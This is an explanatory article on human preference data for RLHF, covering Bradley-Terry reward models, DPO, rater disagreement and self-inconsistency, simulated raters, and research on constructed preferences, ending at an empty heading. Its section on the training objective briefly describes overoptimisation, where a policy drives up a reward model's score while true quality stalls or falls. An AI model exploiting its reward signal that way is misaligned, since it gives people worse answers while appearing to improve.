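# Noise and context-dependence in human preference data, and what simulated raters miss

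## What are preference data, and what is a simulated rater?

Preference data are records of judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers of AI systems, especially chatbots, collect many of these judgements and train their systems to produce the kind of output that people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful for tasks like writing a condolence letter. Nobody has a rule that computes the quality of such a letter, and a perfect one is hard to write, but most people can read two and pick the better one. The person, program or model that picks is called a rater, and the record of each choice is called a preference label. Human raters are slow and cost money, so developers often replace them with a program or a language model, which is called a simulated rater.

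The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious scoring rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, with about 40 contractors as raters. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

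### From one judgement to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

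The standard training record of that judgement, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, has three parts: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The reason is missing. The Ramaphosa answer was more up to date, and it was also longer and more guarded; any of these could have decided the matter and the record would look the same. The record also omits who was judging, which answer stood on the left, and whether the rater was tired. Anything that affected a label but does not appear in the training data is hidden context. (PRISM itself does store some facts about its participants.)

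A developer needs many thousands of such records. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each. Ranking saves time because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The developer then fits a preference model, also called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To fit it, the developer adjusts the network until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

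What "tend to" means here comes from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1 and 88% if A is ahead by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players gives the odds of a win.

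The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the rater actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training lowers its average over the whole dataset, which makes the exercise an ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

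| Preferred score minus rejected score | Chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Suppose an untrained preference model gives both presidents' names a score of 0. The loss is 0.69, and training raises Ramaphosa's score relative to Zuma's. Once Ramaphosa is ahead by 2, the loss is only 0.13, and further training changes the scores little. If the model had started with Zuma ahead by 2, the loss would have been 2.13, and training would have corrected the scores more strongly.

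Under Bradley-Terry, the raters' inconsistency sets the scale of the scores. If 73 of 100 people judging this pair choose Ramaphosa, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, where the formula gives 73%. If all 100 choose Ramaphosa, no finite gap is best, and fitting drives the scores apart as far as the network and the other data allow. The scores would therefore change if the raters became more or less careless, even if nobody's opinion of South African presidents changed. When a pair has only one label, the network's estimate of the odds has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

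The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they used the average score of answers their contractors had written.

Next comes the policy, the system whose behaviour the developer wants to improve. It writes an answer to a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

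$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, normally the same system before this stage, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement. The penalty is needed because the scores are only estimates. Enough training against them leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Overoptimisation can also happen without further training, when a developer has the policy produce many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

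Suppose the reference copy gives two answers equally often. At the optimum of the objective above, the policy gives the higher-scoring answer $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$ times as often as the other, where the gap is the difference in their scores. With β at 1, a gap of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. With β at 0.1, the same gap means about 485 million to 1, and a half-point scoring error is enough to produce odds of about 150 to 1. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, but small errors in a preference model can still become large in the policy.

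Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate preference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, because scores determine the optimal policy, any policy also implies a set of scores. An answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference copy, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the labels. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on pairs that the implied scores rank in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO therefore relies on the same assumptions as the Bradley-Terry formula.

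### What the formula takes for granted

One assumption is that each output has a single score for a given prompt. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C can then prefer C to A only by mistake. Correctness, length and tone must also be combined into one number. Someone might want just a name when settling a bet but a full paragraph when writing an essay. Unless the prompt shows which they are doing, the Ramaphosa answer has no single score for that person.

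The formula also makes the error rate depend only on the score difference. With a gap of 2, a rater picks the lower-scoring answer 12% of the time, whatever the subject and however expert or tired the rater is. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. At a gap of 5, the plain formula gives the better clip a 99.3% chance of being chosen. Their correction lowers this to about 94%, and the chance can never exceed 95%.

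Finally, labels have to be independent of one another and interchangeable across people and occasions. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pairs from one contractor's ranking were so strongly correlated that the preference model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate judgements. Keeping all the pairs from a ranking together in one training step prevented this. Interchangeability is harder to achieve. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each rater a reliability number k and sets the chance of preferring A to $\sigma(k(r_A - r_B))$. A rater with k at 0 chooses at random, and one with a large k almost always prefers the response with the higher score r. This approach still assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and differ only in how closely they follow it.

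Practitioners already know this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists much the same assumptions and adds that they often fail in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the formula remains in use because it gives a simple loss, and that nobody should expect it to capture every source of variation in preferences.

### Kinds of noise

"Noise" refers to several things that call for different remedies. One is disagreement, where different people give different labels to the same thing. For example, two friends share a curry, and one finds it too hot while the other finds it mild. Another is within-person inconsistency, as when one of those friends calls the dish mild on Monday and too hot on Friday.

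Preference labels alone may not show whether raters have different stable preferences or are guessing. Suppose 100 labels on a pair of answers split 50–50. Half the raters may reliably prefer short answers and the other half long ones, or all of them may be guessing. A Bradley-Terry model would fit a score gap of zero in both cases, even though there are two groups to serve in the first and nothing to learn in the second. Telling these cases apart requires repeated judgements by the same people. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a study in which 33 annotators judged the same material twice, once by rating each answer separately and once by choosing between two. The study found mismatches both between annotators and between the same annotator's ratings and choices.

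The other distinction is between random and systematic error. If a kitchen scale reads a few grams too high or too low at random, averaging ten readings largely cancels the errors. If somebody forgot to zero the scale with the bowl on it, every reading is too high by the weight of the bowl, and repeated readings only make the cook more confident in the wrong figure. Among raters, an accidental click is a random error, while a habit of rewarding confident answers even when they are wrong is a systematic one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions this habit as a known weakness of human labelling.

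The two distinctions are independent. Someone who always picks the answer on the left is inconsistent, since swapping the answers reverses the label, but the error is perfectly predictable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that if a person picks A over B in three situations out of four because different legitimate considerations come to mind, that is a weak preference, and training on it is defensible. But no system should learn variation that depends on the wording of the question or the order of the answers, and some people have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. A model of random choice does not separate these cases. Two raters may also each be consistent and differ only because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Asking each of them the same question twice will not reveal this difference.

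We can only call a label an error if we have a reference for which output is correct. A question about who is president of South Africa has a factual answer, but for a poem the reference may be a majority vote or an expert's opinion. In that case, the flip rate (the share of labels that name the wrong output) is only as reliable as that vote or opinion.

### Three kinds of simulated rater

A programmed rater scores each output with a function written by a researcher and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researcher can leave the labels error-free or add mistakes, for instance by reversing one label in ten.

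An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a prompt and one or more answers and told to compare or score the answers. Its choices don't come from a known scoring function, so researchers have to measure how well they match people's.

A simulated user is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation. It is either prompted to play a user or trained on real users' messages. It may also judge the conversation, or the developer may use a separate LLM judge.

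Researchers use programmed raters mainly to test algorithms. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, explain that real human input is too slow for trying out many candidate methods, and that a known scoring function lets researchers measure exactly how good the trained system is by the true standard. Researchers can't observe that standard when the raters are human. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, report that most work on training simulated robots and similar agents from preferences uses programmed raters, usually error-free ones.

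For the question about the president, a programmed rater could be a rule that gives a point for the name Ramaphosa. The rule would be correct but would measure nothing else about the answer. Developers do train systems on automatic checks like this in mathematics and coding, where a program can test the result directly and doesn't need to simulate a person's taste. Liu and colleagues note that such checks work only where an output is objectively verifiable, and that they leave out tone, safety and most of what people mean by helpfulness.

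Researchers use LLM judges where no such rule exists and human labels cost too much. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks the better of two answers using a written set of principles, and its picks become the preference labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) instead used LLM judges to let researchers try out experiments cheaply before running them with people, so it added random errors to the judges' labels to make them more like human ones.

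Training an assistant for long conversations requires someone to write back, not just judge single responses, and simulated users fill this role. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give the usual reasons for using a model instead of people. Access to people is limited, simulation is cheap and easy to scale, and no member of the public has to deal with a half-trained system. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark built on mathematics tutoring and document writing, reports that its simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. In Suh and colleagues' set-up, the simulated user has a goal that the assistant cannot see, and the conversation runs for at most five exchanges. Two LLM judges who can see the goal then score the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward,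 with no person involved.

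## How often do people disagree with each other and with themselves?

Citing earlier studies, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20–40% of the labels in the data used to train language models are noisy. They count a label as noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as the choices of domain experts. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the noise rate was 19–37% for crowd workers and 15–34% for LLM judges. LLM judges had a rate of about 41% on Meta's data about helpfulness and safety. Preference models had rates of 21–37% across four datasets.

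In HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpful and harmless chatbot answers that Anthropic published in 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers 63% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) compared the choices of fifty new raters with the existing labels. The raters matched 56.1% of the labels, and random guessing would have matched about 50%.

### From agreement to an error rate

These percentages do not translate directly into error rates. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two raters each pick the wrong one with probability e, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

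$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e).$$

If two raters make independent errors at the same rate e, 63% agreement means e(1 − e) = 0.185, so e is about 24.5%. Both raters are right on 57% of pairs and both wrong on 6%. The 56.1% agreement that Wu found gives an error rate of about 32.5%.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers were wrong equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers were wrong on every pair where the two groups differed, which is 37% of all pairs. If the researchers were wrong on 10% of pairs, the crowd workers' error rate would be about 34%. The noise rates that Gao and colleagues collected also depend on how accurate their reference is.

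The calculation also treats all pairs as equally hard. Suppose instead that everybody gets 26% of the pairs right and tosses a coin on the other 74%. Two raters still agree 63% of the time, because they match on all the easy pairs and on half of the hard ones. But the average error rate is now 37%, and every error falls on a hard pair. Raters can also agree perfectly on a pair and all be wrong, if a confidently worded wrong answer fools everybody.

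The inference fails altogether if people differ in taste. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 24.5% of people disagree with the majority. Two people chosen at random would again agree 63% of the time, because the arithmetic is the same, with e now the size of the minority instead of the rate of mistakes. Only repeated judgements would separate the two cases, because raters who make random mistakes would match their own earlier choices 63% of the time, while raters with settled tastes would match them every time.

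### How filtering raises agreement

Newer datasets usually come with a figure for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. With two equally popular choices, $p_e$ is 50%, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. If raters use a graded scale, researchers often use a weighted version in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 then counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

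Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. For HelpSteer2, they included the pairs that Nvidia had left out of the public release because raters disagreed too much.

The dataset makers report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control. These scores are for single answers, so the kappas are not directly comparable with the 0.389 for preferences. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has over 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators and reports a kappa of 0.890. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels. They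 collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

A filter like this raises agreement even if the labels are random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will always make the same choice, and keeping only those three labels gives perfect agreement on every pair. The effect on HelpSteer3-Preference must be weaker, since its scale had six options and some pairs started with only three labels. Still, the 0.890 was calculated from the labels that were kept, so it is weak evidence of how often two of those annotators would agree on a new pair. Wang and colleagues dropped the most contested pairs partly because they took large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective, so the filter probably removed differences in taste along with mistakes.

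Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The question format matters too. The five experts judging paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) agreed more closely when they compared two at a time than when they scored each one separately. This held in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. Neither study involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but the results suggest that an agreement figure reported for a preference dataset may not apply to a different question or format.

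### What people disagree about

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, traces disagreement to three interacting sources: the material, the task and the annotators. For instance, people from different backgrounds may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

The most detailed study of why raters disagree in preference data is by Zhang and colleagues. They looked for pairs on which raters had picked different winners, leaving out those where every rater had called a tie or had only a slight preference. This left 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one answer significantly better while others found the other significantly better, so these were probably not close calls.

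The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. In one pair, both answers addressed the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", but one had 356 words and the other had 53. In another, the answers took the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software) in two different but fair ways. One described itself as robust and scalable, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input.

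| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |

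The columns add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Length is the most common reason in both datasets. These raters were divided about length. Preference models have a reputation for rewarding long answers, and one that always favours the longer answer would go against many of these raters' preferences.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual predilections and not from annotator errors. Their table makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The "errors" row counts faults in the chatbots' answers, which some raters miss or forgive, and no row counts the raters' own mistakes. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the researchers would still have seen a long answer and a short one, and could have attributed the disagreement to length. The researchers also agreed only moderately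 with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Their study does establish that most contested pairs contain a difference over which sensible people could disagree, but it doesn't establish how many raters would have made the same choice a week later.

### Separating taste from changes of mind

Psychologists who study judgements of art, faces and voices have a standard way to pose that problem. They write the score that person p gives to item i on occasion t as a sum:

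$$y_{pit} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_{pi} + e_{pit}.$$

Here μ is the overall average and $a_i$ is how much better or worse people in general find the item. The term $b_p$ is a stable difference between people, such as one person's habit of scoring everything high. The term $c_{pi}$ is the person-by-item difference, one person's lasting like or dislike of this particular item. The term $e_{pit}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

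Suppose Ana and Ben each score a short answer and a long one on Monday.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The two answers have the same average, so neither is better overall. Ana scores 10 points above the general average and Ben 10 points below. Subtracting those differences leaves Ana's score for the short answer 10 points up and her score for the long one 10 points down, with the reverse for Ben. We can't tell from Monday's scores whether this remainder is taste or chance. If both give the same scores on Friday, it looks like taste. Suppose instead that on Friday Ana gives the short answer 60 and the long one 80, while Ben gives them 60 and 40. Each person's averages for the two answers are then equal over the two days, so the whole remainder was variation from one occasion to the next.

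The algebra shows why no quantity of single judgements can replace the Friday session. With one score per person and item, $c_{pi}$ and $e_{pit}$ only ever appear added together, and recruiting a thousand more people adds a thousand more such sums. When the same person scores the same item twice, everything except e cancels:

$$y_{pi1} - y_{pi2} = e_{pi1} - e_{pi2}.$$

If the errors in a participant's two scores for the same picture are independent and equally variable, the variance of the error e is half the average squared difference between those scores. Subtracting it from the variance of the remainder leaves the variance due to taste. The method in *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how far people agree about the effects of artworks, therefore requires every participant to rate every picture twice.

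The term for stable differences between people is ambiguous. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that someone with high average scores may find more voices attractive, or may just use the top of the scale more. This matters less for preference labels. When Ana compares two answers, her general generosity raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect her choice, but her lasting tastes and her changes of mind still do.

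People who rate the same item twice may remember their first rating and copy it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* tested this with ratings of images and found that memory contributed little. A rater's judgments may also shift as a whole between sessions, so *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* adds separate terms for time and for its interactions with people and items. One of the two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), who labelled a rhetorical device in research papers, shows this kind of shift. This annotator called 5.6% of the examples from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, and the share was flat within each batch.

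### When people judge the same thing twice

Few preference datasets include planned repeat judgements by the same person, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set. Its participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated their preferred answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better".

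The sample is too small to be sure that strong preferences are more stable, and the 59% comes from only 29 comparisons. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be shifts to a tie rather than reversals. Still, about a third of the choices changed, even though participants were judging answers to their own questions after only three days and a choice counted as the same if its strength changed from "much better" to "slightly better".

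If people's choices on different occasions are independent, two randomly chosen people cannot, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. By the earlier formula, 68% self-agreement implies a 20% chance of departing from one's usual choice. Two people with the same usual choice would then agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite ones 32%. If HH-RLHF's raters had been equally inconsistent, their 63% agreement would mean that two raters shared the same underlying preference about 86% of the time, and most of their disagreement would come from people failing to repeat their own choices. The 68% and 63% figures come from different tasks, so this is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how much repeating a few questions can change the interpretation of an agreement rate. Self-agreement also limits how well a simulated rater can predict a person's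 labels.

Annotators agree with themselves more often on other tasks. The two annotators who labeled the rhetorical device gave the same label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats, or 76% and 84%. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports that judgments were highly stable when annotators saw the same pair again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. The same annotators agreed poorly with each other about meaning, which suggests lasting differences in how they understood similarity. For preferences, the share of disagreement that comes from differences in taste rather than changes of mind may be different.

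### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for unplanned repeats, meaning pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They found these pairs by comparing the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were inconsistent.

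Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. The embeddings for PRISM compared the prompts, but people scored the answers. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the person scored two different answers. The other 65 pairs had identical answers, and in 44 of those the same model wrote both.

In the 44 strictest cases, an annotator's two scores were 35 points apart on average. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container for a treasure-hunting game) got 89 and 15 from a single annotator.

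We can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from them, though, without knowing how many of the 547 pairs under the 15-point threshold also had identical answers. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and that the average difference was 23.7 points. These numbers are hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683. Even if the remaining 547 pairs all differed by nearly 15 points, the 136 would have to differ by about 59 on average to produce 23.7. They fit better with a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The researchers also selected that pool by prompt similarity, so it may largely consist of different answers to the same question.

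Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and was confused or inattentive in 4. They took the last case to be a genuine but unsettled view. All 44 were in the sample because the scores differed, so the proportions can't be generalized to PRISM as a whole. The sorting also depended partly on the type of content. The researchers reasoned that nobody can have a real preference about a greeting, and they put all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk under "no real preference".

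The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Going by the coding rules in the appendix, 27% of the 392 judgements on these four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. So about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" judgements were sensible.

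The remaining three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers considered them equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
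| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the security prompts, more than a fifth of the annotators changed their scores by over 30 points, but the average barely moved because the increases and decreases cancelled out. This would happen if people were unsure of their own view. On the reactor prompts, the average dropped by 15 points, so the annotators tended to move the same way, and one went from 100 to 0. They may have been reacting to wording that should not matter, or to a real difference between the prompts. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reasonable person might find the higher-scoring reactor prompt more alarming. It asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, whereas the other asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

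Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to measure inconsistency without having anyone rate the same prompt twice. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread of ratings picked at random from the same person. Like any single-occasion measure, this cannot distinguish inconsistency from careful judgment, because someone who rates a mild privacy prompt 20 and a serious one 90 will also have a wide spread. Still, the measure varied far more between themes than between annotators, and age, income, education and politics explained almost none of the variation. If actual inconsistency follows the same pattern, developers cannot avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

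Planned repeats would add little to the cost of labeling. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, a developer pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. If self-agreement were around 68%, those 500 repeats would be enough to estimate the whole group's rate to within about 4 percentage points. Judging individual raters takes more repeats. The researchers suggest at least 15 to 20 per person, but even with 20 the margin is about 20 points either way, too wide to tell a careful rater from a fairly careless one.

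## Why does a person's choice change with context and mood?

Asking people the same question repeatedly shows how often they change their answers, but not why. A rater may have a settled preference and sometimes report it wrongly, which is how the Bradley-Terry model treats every change of answer. The rater may instead work out a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or have no opinion and pick something only because the form requires an answer.

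In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often form their preferences only when asked for them. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Theories of rational choice assume that a preference doesn't depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked, but Slovic argues that people's preferences depend on both.

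### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence that context changes a person's choices comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 asked more for the riskier one. A student who puts a single value on each bet should ask more for the one they chose.

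Carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless students would make the opposite mistake too. If students made random errors equally often when choosing and pricing, the two columns below would be about equal.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
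| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment, they rated their preference for the bet they had chosen as strongly when they later reversed as when they stayed consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. Slovic reports a later test of this explanation, in which reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes had no dollar figure to start from, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass.

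Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic reports that for one typical pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott then tried to discredit the finding in experiments with stronger incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but people who label chatbot answers seldom work under such conditions.

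In a more recent defence of stable preferences, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) start by accepting that people are erratic. They describe a 1951 experiment in which people could accept or refuse a bet with a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. The prize varied, and each person saw each version of the bet up to 14 times over several weeks. One person always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, their acceptance rate rose steadily with the prize. Bradley-Terry assumes this kind of behaviour, in which people have stable underlying values but choose less consistently when the options are close.

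Loomes and Pogrebna used this regularity to measure what a bet is worth to someone without asking for a price. They repeatedly offered a choice between the bet and various sums of money, and looked for the sum at which the person took the bet half the time. With values measured this way, the reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. But when the same people stated their prices directly, the usual strong pattern of reversals came back. People answered both types of question in a regular way, so although random error can explain why a person's choices vary, it can't explain why the two types gave different results.

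Chatbot ratings allow a rough version of the same comparison. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 returning PRISM participants each talk to four chatbots side by side, then rank the four conversations and score each one from 0 to 100. The conversation they ranked first also got their highest score in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Unlike the gambling reversals, the mismatches in the other trials have no known direction, so many of them may be slips.

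### Answers without opinions

The idea that people answer questions on which they have no opinion goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. Ghafouri and colleagues cite his 1964 study, which found only a weak correlation between the answers the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held a fixed view and everyone else was in effect answering at random.

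Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same correlations. If everybody had a stable opinion but the question measured it poorly, each interview would add new error, and the correlation between two interviews would be low no matter how far apart they were. After correcting for this kind of error, Achen found that the underlying opinions were very stable. The correlations alone cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict them.

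More direct evidence shows that some people answer without having an opinion. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave a view, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys in general can change the results dramatically. A labelling form that offers only "A is better" and "B is better" does not let raters give that answer.

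A missing opinion is hard to distinguish from one that the rater constructs on the spot. One PRISM participant gave a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference, since the reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on which thought came to mind first. That is plausible, but a participant who had stopped caring about the task could have given the same two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which makes inattention less likely as a general explanation. However, an attentive rater can still have no view.

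### Wording and order

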